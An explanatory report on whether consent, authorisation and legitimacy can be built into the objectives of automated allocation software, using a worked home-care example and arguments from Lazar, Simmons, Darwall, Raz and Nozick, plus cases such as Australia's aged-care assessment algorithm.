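# Whether consent and legitimacy can be formalised as objectives in automated allocation systems

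## What is an allocation system's objective, and what are consent, authority and legitimacy?

Public bodies and charities hand out many things they do not sell, such as hours of home care, school places, donated organs and beds in homeless shelters. There is rarely enough for everyone who qualifies, so somebody has to decide who gets how much. An allocation system is software that makes or recommends that decision. Some allocation systems apply a points table that officials wrote. Others search through the possible ways of sharing the good and pick the one that scores highest on a stated measure. That measure, which is a function of outcomes, is the system's objective.

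Political philosophers also ask what gives anyone the right to hand out scarce goods. Two common answers are that the people affected agreed, and that the decision-maker holds an office with a legitimate claim to decide. A council can fairly easily include waiting time or medical need in an objective. Whether it can also include consent or legitimacy depends on what an objective can contain and on what those two words mean.

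### The allocation problem

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, give the standard form of the problem. A designer has m items to share among n people. An allocation x is a table in which the entry x_ij is the share of item j that goes to person i, and the feasible set X contains every allocation that the supply and the rules permit. Each person i has a utility u_i(x), a number for how well the allocation serves them. In the simplest version it is a weighted sum of what they receive, with a_ij standing for the worth of item j to person i:

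u_i(x) = Σ_j a_ij x_ij

A welfare function f then combines the n utilities into one number, and the system solves:

maximise f(u_1(x), …, u_n(x)) over all x in X

A constraint is a condition that removes options from X before the system applies the objective, whatever those options would gain. In the standard problem the designer chooses both the objective and the constraints, and the recipients contribute only their values a_ij. (Shirali and colleagues go on to propose that recipients also report which objective they prefer.)

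Suppose a council has 10 hours of home care a week to divide among three people. Ana now receives 4 hours, Ben 3 and Cara 3, written (4, 3, 3). The council's software proposes (2, 4, 4). Under this change, Ana would lose 2 points of utility, and Ben and Cara would gain 3 points each. If the software's objective is the sum of the three utilities, the proposed allocation scores 4 points higher than the current one.

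The sum is only one choice of f. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) lists two others that economists use: the utility of the worst-off person (the max-min rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls) and the product of everyone's utilities. These objectives can favour different allocations. Suppose that an hour is worth 1 point to Ana and 3 points to Ben or Cara, which fits the figures above. The utilities are then 4, 9 and 9 under the present allocation and 2, 12 and 12 under the proposal. The sum rises from 22 to 26, but the minimum falls from 4 to 2 and the product falls from 324 to 288, so a council that used either of the latter two would keep the present allocation. A council that maximised the sum would go further than the proposal and give Ana no hours, because the allocation (0, 5, 5) scores 30. To prevent that while still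 using the sum, it would have to add a constraint, such as a minimum of 2 hours for each person.

Real institutions often use none of these formulas. Drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster's study of how local institutions ration goods, Das identifies three principles based on a person's welfare. Homelessness services in most of the United States give priority to those in greatest need. Selective schools often take the pupils who will be best off afterwards, however little the school adds. Battlefield medics treat those whom treatment will help most. These principles conflict in practice. Das notes that transplant programmes commonly put the sickest patients first, even where earlier transplants for healthier patients might give better results overall, because the alternative leaves people feeling that society could abandon them.

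Suppose the council settles on the sum, with the floor. It could still have arrived at (2, 4, 4) in three ways: Ana agreed to the change at a review meeting, the council never asked her, or she refused and the council moved the hours anyway. The total is 26 in every case, because the welfare function depends only on utilities, and the utilities depend only on hours. The minimum and the product take the same inputs, so they would not distinguish the three cases either.

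The points in this example measure how much the hours benefit each person. Ana may also be upset that the council overruled her, and a designer could subtract points for that. But her distress is separate from her refusal, since she could refuse without being upset or agree while upset.

### Consent and authorisation

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) describes it as a transformation, in which A's consent makes it permissible for B to do something that was impermissible before. Wanting something does not have this effect. If Ana would be glad to have fewer visits but nobody has asked her, her gladness may make the change kinder, but it does not give the council permission to make it. She can also consent to a change she doesn't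 want. She might agree to give up two hours that she would much rather keep, because Ben has just come home from hospital, and she would still be 2 points worse off.

Because consent is an act, it has conditions that a preference lacks. One is that others can tell it has taken place. Lazar imagines someone who lends a car to a friend while abroad. A neighbour who sees the friend driving off has reason to step in, unless the friend can show the keys or the owner has sent word. Publicity also lets people check that consent is current, since a person who gave it can take it back. The usual requirements, as Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, state them, are that consent be informed and voluntary. Ana has to know enough about the change to reach a considered view, and she has to have a reasonable alternative to saying yes. If a caseworker told her that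 she would lose all four hours unless she signed, her signature is worth very little. (Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that many high-stakes automated systems could meet these conditions.)

Whether the council needs Ana's consent at all depends on what gives it power over the hours. If she holds an award of four hours that runs until next spring, cutting it in October may well wrong her unless she agrees. If the council is entitled to reassign the hours each week, it ought to hear her complaint but can go ahead without her consent.

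Authorisation is the grant to a person, an office or a system of the right to decide, within a stated scope and for a stated time. Lazar treats it as a relative of consent that is more institutional and, in politics, collective. Like consent, it makes permissible what would otherwise be impermissible, and the people who gave it can withdraw it. But it also gives people some reason to go along with a decision because of who made it, even if they would have decided differently, which consent does not. In his example, a town appoints a hundred litter constables in secret and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. A real constable's order would give the passer-by some reason to comply, but this constable cannot show that the town appointed anybody, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to create the authority has failed.

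Ana's consent would cover one change to her own hours, while authorisation would determine who decides such changes for everyone on the list, including people who voted against the councillors. A council that acts within its authorisation may be able to move the hours without wronging Ana, even if she refuses. Without her consent or a valid authorisation, the council's only justification is the 4-point gain.

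### Having the right, and seeming to have it

Legitimacy has two senses that writers on automation often conflate. Normative legitimacy is having the right to decide for others, while descriptive legitimacy is the public's belief that someone has that right, a usage that Stone and Mittelstadt trace to the sociologist Max Weber. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) explicitly adopts the descriptive sense, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. He distinguishes this from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives. He argues that legitimacy concerns what right someone has to set those objectives, and whether the people subject to them accept that right.

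The two senses often coincide, since people tend to believe in institutions that have earned it. Stone and Mittelstadt give Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as counterexamples, all of which had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect the gap to be wider for automated decisions, because firms keep the software secret, computation seems objective, and people stop questioning a system they deal with every week. These reasons for suspicion do not measure how often the public is wrong, but they are enough to show that a survey cannot settle whether a system has earned people's belief. If a council finds that 80 per cent of residents are content with its software, that helps it judge whether they will cooperate with it, but does not establish whether the council was entitled to cut Ana's hours.

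The sources use "legitimacy" in different senses. Lazar uses it only for power that its holders exercise according to proper rules, and calls the right to hold that power "authority". Stone and Mittelstadt, like most political philosophers, call that right "legitimacy", and this report uses "normative legitimacy" in their sense.

### Who, how and what

Lazar asks three questions about power that some people hold over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and who they are to hold it. Stone and Mittelstadt apply these to automated decisions. In the home-care case, the "what" question is whether the council is spending the money on care or rewarding the streets that voted for it. The "how" question is whether the software scores all three people by the same rules and from correct records, and whether Ana gets notice, reasons and a chance to reply. The "who" question is why the council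 may move Ana's hours but Ben's brother may not.

Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how decisions are made. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that no amount of them settles who is entitled to make those decisions. In their main example, you are a gifted investor and your friend is a reckless one. You would manage your friend's money honestly and far better than your friend does, but you are still not entitled to take control of it.

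The same point holds for Ana. If Ben's brother obtained the council's program and data and ran them at home, he would get (2, 4, 4), with the same error rate and the same score on every fairness test, but he would have no right to reassign anyone's hours. So whatever gives the council its right, if it has one, cannot be a property that the two calculations share, and this rules out every property that audits of fairness and accuracy examine.

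Some philosophers disagree, holding an instrumental view on which the right to exercise power comes only from using it well. They can explain the brother's case by arguing that a town in which relatives could reassign care hours would soon allocate them badly. That may be true, but the explanation depends on how the town arranges its official roles. So even on the instrumental view, the accuracy of this one calculation does not give the person running it a right to act on it.

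In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) gives the example of the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds the Board's rulings often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook set it up unilaterally.

The other two questions still matter. If the law that empowers the council requires equal treatment, a discriminatory allocation falls outside the council's powers, and its right to rule doesn't cover that decision. An important enough end can also justify an act by someone with no right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of enforcing the law against murder in apartheid South Africa, which they think was permissible even though the regime was illegitimate.

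Software can also change who decides without anybody intending it. Stone and Mittelstadt do not require a council that already has a lawful power to ration care to justify that power again. But if the council buys a program whose supplier decided how many points an hour of care is worth to Ana, the supplier shares in the decision without authorisation from voters or statute.

Australia has had a recent dispute of this kind over home care. Under its Support at Home programme, an assessor interviews the older person and an algorithm turns the answers into one of eight funding levels, which run from 10,731 to 78,106 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that assessors cannot replace the automated result on eligibility, funding or priority, even when they think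 it is clinically wrong. Critics say the algorithm underestimates need, a "how" complaint that better data might fix. The objection that assessors cannot change the result is a "who" complaint, and it would remain even if the algorithm were more accurate. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal administration, recommended a law to let assessors override the tool without having tested its clinical accuracy. The two complaints overlap here, because part of the Ombudsman's reason for wanting the override is that the algorithm makes mistakes.

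### Three places for consent

The council can make Ana's answer count by including it in the objective or by treating it as a constraint or as a decision right outside the calculation.

If consent is a term in the objective, it is weighed against the other terms. The council might subtract a penalty p from the total whenever an allocation takes hours from someone who has refused. The proposed move is then worth 4 − p. If p is 3, the move goes ahead despite Ana's refusal, but if p is 5, it does not. If she agrees, there is no penalty and the hours move. The council also has to set a penalty for the case where nobody asked her, which could be anywhere from zero to p.

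A constraint removes options from the list. The council instructs the software to discard every allocation that gives someone fewer hours than they have now, unless that person has agreed. If Ana refuses, or nobody asks her, (2, 4, 4) is ruled out, and would be even if the gain were 400 points instead of 4. Since all ten hours are already in use, (4, 3, 3) is the only allocation left until somebody agrees to give something up. If Ana agrees to give up one hour and no more, the constraint must include that limit and keep her at 3 hours or more. If the software recorded only "yes" and dropped her protection, maximising the sum would cut her to the council's floor of 2 hours at the point values given earlier.

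A decision right is the standing of a person or an office to settle a given matter, whichever way they settle it. If Ana holds the right over her own hours, the software can still draw up the proposal and show her the 4-point gain, but her answer fixes the result. If nobody asks her, the matter remains unsettled and the council has no decision to carry out.

If Ana simply accepts or refuses this proposal, the constraint and the decision right lead to the same hours. The results differ when she wants something the objective does not favour. Suppose losing two hours would lower her score by 7 points and the total by 1, but she still wants to give them up. Under the constraint, her agreement puts (2, 4, 4) back on the list, but the software chooses (4, 3, 3) because it scores higher. Under the decision right, her agreement is enough to move the hours.

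The person who holds a decision right need not be the person whose care is being decided. The override that the Australian Ombudsman recommends would give the decision right to the assessor. An older person who disagreed with both the assessor and the algorithm would still have to appeal.

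## Why might consent, authority and relationships resist being measured?

A council can easily record Ana's answer in a database. If it then scores the answer as a term in the objective, enough points on the other side will outweigh it. Several philosophers, most of them writing about states, promises and friendships rather than software, give reasons to think that consent, authority and close relationships do not survive that step. Put together, their reasons make an argument with four premises:

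1. Consent is a power to change what others may do, and whether a person has used it does not depend on what she wants or how much she gains.
2. An arrangement can do a great deal of good without having any right over a particular person.
3. Good results are the wrong kind of reason for a claim to be obeyed, so they cannot support one even in part.
4. Some relationships consist partly in a refusal to trade them, and they create reasons that only the people in them have.

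If all four claims are true, an objective that adds up people's welfare leaves something out, and measuring welfare better would not fix the omission. But a person can accept some of the claims and reject others. For example, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who gave the claims about consent and about trading friendships their best-known form, thought that good results could justify authority.

### Permission and desire

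Lawyers have long spoken of legal powers, such as the power to make a will. Raz and Neil MacCormick extended the idea to morality in a 1972 exchange, and the term "normative power" dates from then. A normative power is an ability to change rights and duties by an act that the person understands as changing them. Many acts change duties without using such a power. If Ana moves in with her daughter across the county boundary, the council no longer owes her care and may reassign her four hours of care, whatever she had in mind when she moved. But if she signs a form giving up two hours, the council may reassign them because she signed it understanding that it would allow this.

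The online note *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* explains that Raz defines consent by a person's belief rather than her purpose. A person consents when she acts, or fails to act, in the belief that this will change another person's rights or duties, and that it will do so because she acts with that belief. Raz's example is a park with a notice at the gate requiring everyone who enters to keep certain rules. A visitor who reads the notice and walks in has agreed to the rules, even though she came to enjoy the park and may think the rules silly.

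So the visitor can consent to something she does not want, as Ana does when she gives up hours she would rather keep. A person can also want something without having consented to it, as when a landlord enters a flat without permission and repaints the kitchen exactly as the tenant had long wished.

These cases strengthen the point that a welfare function cannot distinguish Ana's agreement from her refusal. Even if the council had a complete and accurate ranking of every possible allocation from Ana's point of view (leaving aside how far her circumstances have shaped it), she could have said either yes or no at the review meeting with that same ranking. Since a function gives one output for each input, no function of her preferences, however elaborate, can show which answer she gave.

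Nearly everyone, including philosophers, believes that valid consent makes an impermissible act permissible, as Hurtig observes in *Consent and Normativity*. Philosophers disagree about what sort of act consent is. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, describes two accounts, one on which consent is a choice in the mind and one on which it is a communication to somebody. On the mental account, the entry in the council's database is only evidence of consent, and it can be wrong. On the communicative account, the database can record the act itself, but it is hard to say whether Ana consented if she ticked the wrong box. Singh borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Larry Alexander between wronging someone and being culpable for it. A council that cuts Ana's hours without her real consent has wronged her, but it is not culpable if it believed she had agreed.

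Singh also lists nine conditions for valid consent. Some concern Ana, such as whether she was paying attention and was mentally fit to decide. Others concern the council, such as whether it misled her or controls her, and even perfect knowledge of Ana's mind would not settle whether those were met.

*The Power of Consent* (Healey, 2016) offers a way to resist the first premise, arguing that people's interests explain why consent matters. If that is right, consent may rest on something measurable. But an interest in controlling who comes into one's home can explain why everybody has the power to give or refuse consent without determining the effect of each use of it. Ana may refuse a change that would plainly do her good, and her refusal binds the council even if it is foolish. An account like Healey's could help the council choose which matters should need consent, by asking where people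 have most interest in control, but it would not let the software work out whether Ana had given it.

### The good a council does, and its right over Ana

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. To justify a state is to show that states of its kind are morally acceptable and better than having no state, which anarchists deny. Legitimacy is a state's right over a particular person to impose duties on her, to have her comply and to use force if she does not. Following John Locke, Simmons traces this right to the actual history between the state and the person, and above all to whether she freely agreed.

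He calls the two "independent variables" and compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful, and may treat its willing customers very well, but none of this gives it a right to have you as a customer. If an excellent private care agency sent carers to Cara unasked, it could not bill her for the visits, however much they helped her.

Simmons argues that a good state does not necessarily stand in the right relation to the people it governs, even if its goodness consists in treating people well. His reasons are that good states treat some people badly, and that giving people benefits they did not ask for does not generally earn anyone a right to direct them. A general duty to support just institutions would not help either, because Ana would owe that duty to every just council in the country, so it could not explain why this one decides her hours.

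Simmons holds that a state is either fully legitimate or fully illegitimate towards each individual, so its overall legitimacy can be partial only in the sense that it has the right relation with some people and not others. This is a problem for the council's software because it adds people's points together. The gain of 4 points from (2, 4, 4) describes Ana, Ben and Cara together, so it cannot show that the council stands in the right relation to Ana.

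The main rival view is Immanuel Kant's. He argued that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to join one and accept its laws. On this view, the argument that justifies the state also establishes its right to rule. Simmons doubts that someone who stays out but respects her neighbours' rights injures people who already have the security they want. He also doubts that a duty to enter some civil society amounts to a duty to obey the one she lives in. Kant's argument is stronger for care hours than for states in general, because two bodies cannot both make the final decision about the same ten hours, and if nobody makes it, Ben and Cara may get nothing. But the argument shows only that some body must decide, and the council still has to explain why it should be that body.

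Simmons holds that a state has no claim to authority over people who have not consented, and he acknowledges that most people never chose the state they live in. Two features of home care make this standard less of an obstacle. First, Ana applied for the service, and if the terms she accepted allowed the council to reassign hours each week, she has given it some right over her hours. That right comes from her application, not from the good the council does. Second, the council asks very little of Ana. Simmons is writing about a right to be obeyed, but he notes that some theorists use "legitimacy" to mean only a permission to act, which puts no duty on anyone else. He concedes that the gap between doing good and having a right is smaller in this weaker sense. Since the council can move the hours without Ana having to do anything, a permission may be all it needs.

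### Reasons of the wrong kind

Simmons gives good results some moral weight. On his preferred version of the Lockean view, a state's being of a justified kind gives people moral reasons not to undermine it, and usually to support it. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall argues for separating good results from authority more sharply.

Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain and that pain is bad, which gives anyone a reason to want him to move. Or you could demand, as the person whose foot it is, that he move. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls the second kind of reason second-personal, because it depends on one person's authority to make a claim on another. His book *The Second Person Standpoint* gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, the private has a reason to obey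 that doesn't depend on the value of push-ups. A private who ignores a valid order has not only made a mistake but also wronged the sergeant, and he must answer for it.

Darwall thinks that authority, valid demands, second-personal reasons and accountability form a closed circle. Each implies the others, and nothing outside the circle, including good results, implies any of them. If someone offers you a thousand dollars to believe that it is raining, you have a reason to wish you believed it, but the money has no bearing on whether it is raining. Similarly, a gain of 4 points is a reason to wish that the council had a right to move Ana's hours, but it has no bearing on whether the council has that right.

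Giving the reasons more weight would not help. Darwall (2017) argues in *What Are Moral Reasons?* that obligation is tied to accountability in a way that a recommendation by moral reasons, however weighty, is not. If the council raised the penalty for overriding a refusal from 5 points to 500, the software would override Ana less often, but when it did, the total would not show that she had a complaint. Lazar says that even when a good enough end justifies unauthorised power, the objection to it leaves a moral residue, which the total would omit. He concludes that we have reason to look for arrangements that silence the objection instead of overriding it.

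The strength of this argument depends on whether the circle is really closed. People set up many practices for their results, and those practices then create real claims. A legislature may empower councils to ration care because rationing does good, but a care officer who then makes a decision appeals to the statute, not to that good. Darwall can answer that a practice's usefulness does not by itself make demands within it valid, and that the legislature needed authority to begin with. The premise looks secure for a single decision, where someone in Ana's position can ask who gave the council the right, and "it adds 4 points" does not answer the question. It looks less secure for the choice between whole systems of authority, where it's hard to believe that results don't matter at all.

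### Ana and her carer of nine years

All four of Ana's hours of care come from one carer, Marta, who has visited her for nine years. Suppose the council's software also plans the carers' routes, and calculates that sending Marta to Ben and Cara and a new carer to Ana would save 40 minutes of driving a week. The new carer has the same training, and Ana would keep her four hours. The software counts the 40 minutes as pure gain because its measure of Ana's utility depends only on hours. A designer who noticed that this leaves out Ana's relationship with Marta might ask Ana how many extra minutes of care would make up for losing her.

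In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gives a reason to expect trouble with that question. He calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The sign of this is that slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other. If 60 extra minutes were exactly as good as keeping Marta, then 70 would be better, and Ana may deny that as well. Raz argues that in some relationships this incommensurability is constitutive, meaning that refusing to measure the relationship's worth against other goods is part of having it. Someone who would consider trading away a friend's company is not being a friend. A more precise scale would therefore not solve the designer's problem, because any figure Ana named would be the figure of someone who did not value Marta as a friend does.

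This doesn't mean that friendship outranks everything else. Ana could move to the coast to be near her grandchildren, knowing that she would lose Marta, and still refuse to treat the friendship as something to trade. An economist will reply that the move reveals a rate of exchange anyway, whatever Ana says. That rate might even predict her later choices. But the council would still be wrong to offer her that many minutes and consider the matter closed, because she would reject the exchange itself.

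The economist has a better point about the council, which is not Ana's friend and has to send Marta somewhere. It has to decide whether 40 minutes of driving justify separating the two of them, and Raz's argument is about the attitudes of friends, not of officials filling a rota. The premise therefore doesn't support a ban on weighing the friendship against other people's needs, which the council may have to do. It supports only the narrower claim that the council can't get the weight by asking Ana for her price.

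Samuel Scheffler argues in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997) that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing the other person's needs as giving you reasons you would not otherwise have. When Ana goes into hospital, Marta has a reason to ring the ward that an equally kind carer who has never met Ana lacks. Scheffler thinks a person should normally act on such reasons, although other considerations can override them.

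A designer might try to capture this by awarding b points for every resident who keeps the same carer. But if splitting up Ana and Marta would let two other pairs stay together, the software would split them up, because the change gains 2b points and loses only b. Marta's reason is to look after Ana, and keeping two other pairs together does not satisfy it. The bonus represents a general interest in long relationships, which the council may well have but Marta need not share. However, Marta's reasons do not show that the council must keep her with Ana. Ana would need some further claim to insist on that, such as a promise in her care plan.

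### Authority as a service

Raz's own account of authority is the most serious challenge to the argument. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer is the service conception, on which an authority's function is to mediate between people and the reasons that already apply to them. In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, Himma sets out three theses behind this conception and rejects the central one, the normal justification thesis. The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The pre-emption thesis holds that a directive replaces those reasons in a person's thinking instead of being weighed alongside them. The normal justification thesis holds that the normal way to show that A has authority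 over B is to show that B would comply better with the reasons that apply to B by treating A's directives as binding than by deciding alone.

Traffic rules are the standard example. Drivers all have reason to avoid collisions, and they do this better by accepting the law's choice of side than by each working it out at every bend. Ana sometimes needs a hoist to get out of bed. Suppose that when she judges for herself, she does what she has most reason to do on 70 mornings out of 100, and that she would do so on 90 if she followed her occupational therapist's instructions. By Raz's normal test, the therapist has a good claim to authority over her in this matter. The comparison needs only two success rates, which a council could try to estimate, and no vote, contract or signature. If the right to decide rests on a quantity like this, it looks measurable after all.

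Darwall objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that the test supplies reasons of the wrong kind. His counterexample, which McBride examines in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011), is a financial expert. You would save more sensibly for retirement if you treated her instructions as settling the matter, so you have good reason to do so. But she has no standing to demand that you obey, and you do not have to answer to her if you spend the money instead. McBride reads Raz's answer as depending on two principles about knowledge. Other defenders of Raz say that Darwall has mistaken the argument, and that Raz never infers that a directive binds you from the mere fact that you would do well to treat it as binding. The expert is still a hard case for Raz. She closely resembles the gifted investor whom Stone and Mittelstadt use to show that skill gives no one a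 right to run a friend's affairs, and most people will share the intuition in both cases.

Raz has stressed that passing the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for authority. He adds an independence condition, which excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A matching program might choose Ana's friends better than she does, but it would still have no authority to choose them. Comparing success rates cannot show which matters are Ana's own to decide, so someone has to judge. Who washes and dresses her is plausibly one of them.

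Authority on Raz's account also varies from person to person. If Cara is a retired physiotherapist who judges the hoist as well as any therapist, the therapist's instructions may bind Ana but not Cara. The account also requires that people can form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises it for this in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If a council's software made excellent decisions by a method that nobody outside the supplier could check, the council would probably fail this condition, for much the same reason that Lazar's secretly appointed litter constables failed to acquire authority.

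The test is also harder to apply to the allocation than to the hoist. In the move to (2, 4, 4), the gains go to Ben and Cara, but Raz asks whether Ana would act better on the reasons that apply to her. These need not be selfish, and she may have a strong moral reason to give way to a neighbour just out of hospital. But the 4-point total doesn't measure how strong that reason is. If a designer enters everybody's welfare, equally weighted, as Ana's list of reasons, whatever maximises the sum will pass the test, and the designer will have assumed the conclusion.

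*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of the decisions a democracy tends to reach cannot completely explain its authority. If a panel of geriatricians allocated care a little better than elected councillors, the thesis would favour the panel, but many residents would think their votes had given the councillors a claim to authority that the panel lacked.

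### Consent, public reason and votes

Stone and Mittelstadt ask the same question about automated decisions, considering which of three theories of legitimacy could justify anyone's right to make them. Their argument is philosophical, and they give no data on how often real systems meet the conditions these theories set.

Consent does worst, partly because people cannot agree to a system they do not know is in use. Stone and Mittelstadt also expect that some people will never understand complex software well enough for their agreement to mean much, however good the explanations become. They regard the lack of alternatives as the more serious problem. A defendant cannot choose a court that does not use risk scores, and in some industries every provider automates. Elsewhere the only alternative is one nobody could reasonably use, such as a school two hours away that does not use algorithmic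 admissions. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so the systems they face would more often count as illegitimate under a consent standard. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimise low-risk systems, where going without is a reasonable option. That excludes home care for Ana, who cannot get out of bed without it.

The next candidate is public reason, Rawls's idea that power is legitimate if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Rawls meant this for basic rights and institutions, where he expected enough shared ground to settle most questions. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the design of an automated system raises detailed questions that shared ground can't settle. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about how many low-risk defendants a court should accept detaining by mistake so that it misses fewer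 dangerous ones. Stone and Mittelstadt make exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for groups whose members share many beliefs, such as some professions.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, are more hopeful about this kind of test. They hold that people may be subjected to an algorithm only if principles that each of them could reasonably endorse would allow it. One of their cases is IMPACT, which Washington's public schools used to score teachers. The schools fired roughly the bottom 2 per cent in 2010 and the bottom 5 per cent in 2011. Much of the score came from pupils' test results, although the American Statistical Association has warned that most studies attribute only 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in such results to teachers. Rubel and colleagues argue that schools wrong a teacher if they fire them on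 the basis of a system the teacher could not reasonably endorse.

That is a good reason to object to IMPACT. But a designer can apply the test without asking any teachers, because it concerns what people could endorse and not what they have endorsed. This makes it easier to formalise than consent, but also means that passing the test does not show that anyone has consented. Ana could reasonably endorse principles that allow the council to move her hours and still not have agreed to the move. Simmons makes a similar complaint about Rawls, whom he accuses of narrowing the gap between showing that an arrangement is acceptable and showing that it has a right over someone.

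Stone and Mittelstadt find democratic authorisation the most promising approach. They see the objection to power here as being that some people decide for others and so stand above them, which democracy addresses by giving everyone equal influence over how they are governed. Voters would not have to settle technical questions. When a legislature authorises insurance companies, it sets capital requirements and forbids discrimination but lets the insurers set premiums. Existing legislatures and regulators could do the same for automated systems, provided that elections are fair, candidates campaign on clear policies and people can appeal.

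Real democracies fall short of equal influence because some citizens have far more money and time than others, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a procedure is legitimate only to the degree that it approaches this ideal. They also do not claim that authorised systems will be fairer. Because legitimacy comes in degrees, a researcher could score a council on turnout or access to appeals. But the score would describe how the council got its powers, and it would be the same for (4, 3, 3) and (2, 4, 4), so adding it to both totals could never change which one the software picked.

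### If the service conception is right

Suppose Raz is right about authority despite the example of the financial expert. Then good results are not always the wrong kind of reason for a right to decide, because how well people act on the reasons they already have can support such a right. Simmons's distinction between doing good and having a right still partly holds. The council would not need a past agreement with Ana, but it would have to pass Raz's test with Ana herself, on this matter, and the total for all three residents cannot show that it does. The premises about consent and relationships still stand, since the service conception concerns who may direct other people, and Raz held it alongside his views on both.

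On this view, the council could use measurement to help work out who should decide Ana's hours. It could not then use the same measurements to check each decision and overrule the ones that scored badly, because a directive from someone with authority replaces the reasons behind it, even when that person is wrong.

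## Can a rule about consent be rewritten as an objective?

When the council cuts Ana's care from four hours to two, the allocation is (2, 4, 4) whether she agreed, refused or never heard about it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished end-state principles from historical ones. Under an end-state principle, the justice of a distribution depends only on its shape, such as its total or its smallest share. Under a historical principle, it depends on how the distribution came about, so two identical distributions can differ in justice if people gave goods away in one and had them taken in the other. The sum, minimum and product of utilities are end-state measures, while a rule that the council may cut hours only with the person's agreement is historical.

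A function of the allocation alone cannot express that rule, but software can maximise an objective that also depends on the past. Suppose the software keeps a record h of each person's answer, and the objective takes the pair (x, h) instead of x. Then (2, 4, 4) with Ana's agreement and (2, 4, 4) with her refusal are different inputs, and the designer can score them differently.

### Turning rules into rankings

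Philosophers call this strategy consequentialising, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's standard recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as relevant and count them as part of the act's outcome. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. The restatement succeeds if, in every possible case, the same acts are right and wrong under it as under the original theory.

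The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a method that looks certain to work. The theorist ranks the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every available alternative it forbids. Douglas Portmore, another leading defender of the strategy, calls this the Footian Procedure. Using it, the council would rank every allocation that respects people's refusals above every allocation that does not, and order the allocations within each group by welfare.

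Philosophers rewrite moral rules as objectives for different reasons. Portmore finds consequentialism compelling and wants to avoid its counterintuitive verdicts. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant. Seth Lazar finds the rewriting convenient because it lets him apply decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain. A council's reason would be closest to Lazar's, since its software needs an objective to maximise.

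### A penalty of ten points

Suppose the council sets its penalty for overriding a refusal at 10 points:

score = total welfare − 10 × (number of refusals overridden)

This works with the point values and the two-hour floor used so far, because no reallocation can raise the total by more than 4 points. Any override would lower the score, so the software would choose exactly as if the council had imposed a constraint.

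Now suppose Ben's health gets worse, and an hour becomes worth 10 points to him. If the allocation moves to (2, 4, 4), Ana loses 2 points, Ben gains 10 and Cara gains 3, for a net gain of 11. If Ana refuses, the software subtracts 10, which still leaves a gain of 1, so it takes her hours. Giving both hours to Ben would score even higher. Ana's refusal had protected her only because the others did not need her hours very much, and nobody at the council decided that it should stop protecting her.

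The council could raise the penalty to 1,000 points, and the welfare gain from an override might never be large enough to outweigh it. But a larger penalty does not help when either choice leads to someone being overridden. Suppose a private agency in the same district is two hours short. Unless the council sends it two of Ana's hours, it will take one hour each from two of its own clients, both of whom have refused. Total welfare is the same either way. The penalty is 10 points for overriding Ana and 20 for leaving her hours alone, so the software overrides Ana. With the larger penalty, the totals are 1,000 and 2,000, and the software still overrides her.

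Nozick called a theory of this kind a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought rights are instead side constraints, which a person must not violate even to reduce the total number of violations. The Fraser Institute's Essential Scholars (2022) explains that, for Nozick, using Smith for other people's ends without his consent ignores the fact that he is a separate person with only one life. If Ana has a right of this kind over her hours, the council may not take them without her consent, even to stop an agency from wronging two other people.

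Many people find this odd, since two overrides seem worse than one. Dreier says denying consequentialism has a "paradoxical air", because it means we must sometimes do less good than we could. Consequentialisers usually respond by making the ranking relative to the agent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe can keep his promise or break it to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his, even though a bystander has no good reason to prefer it.

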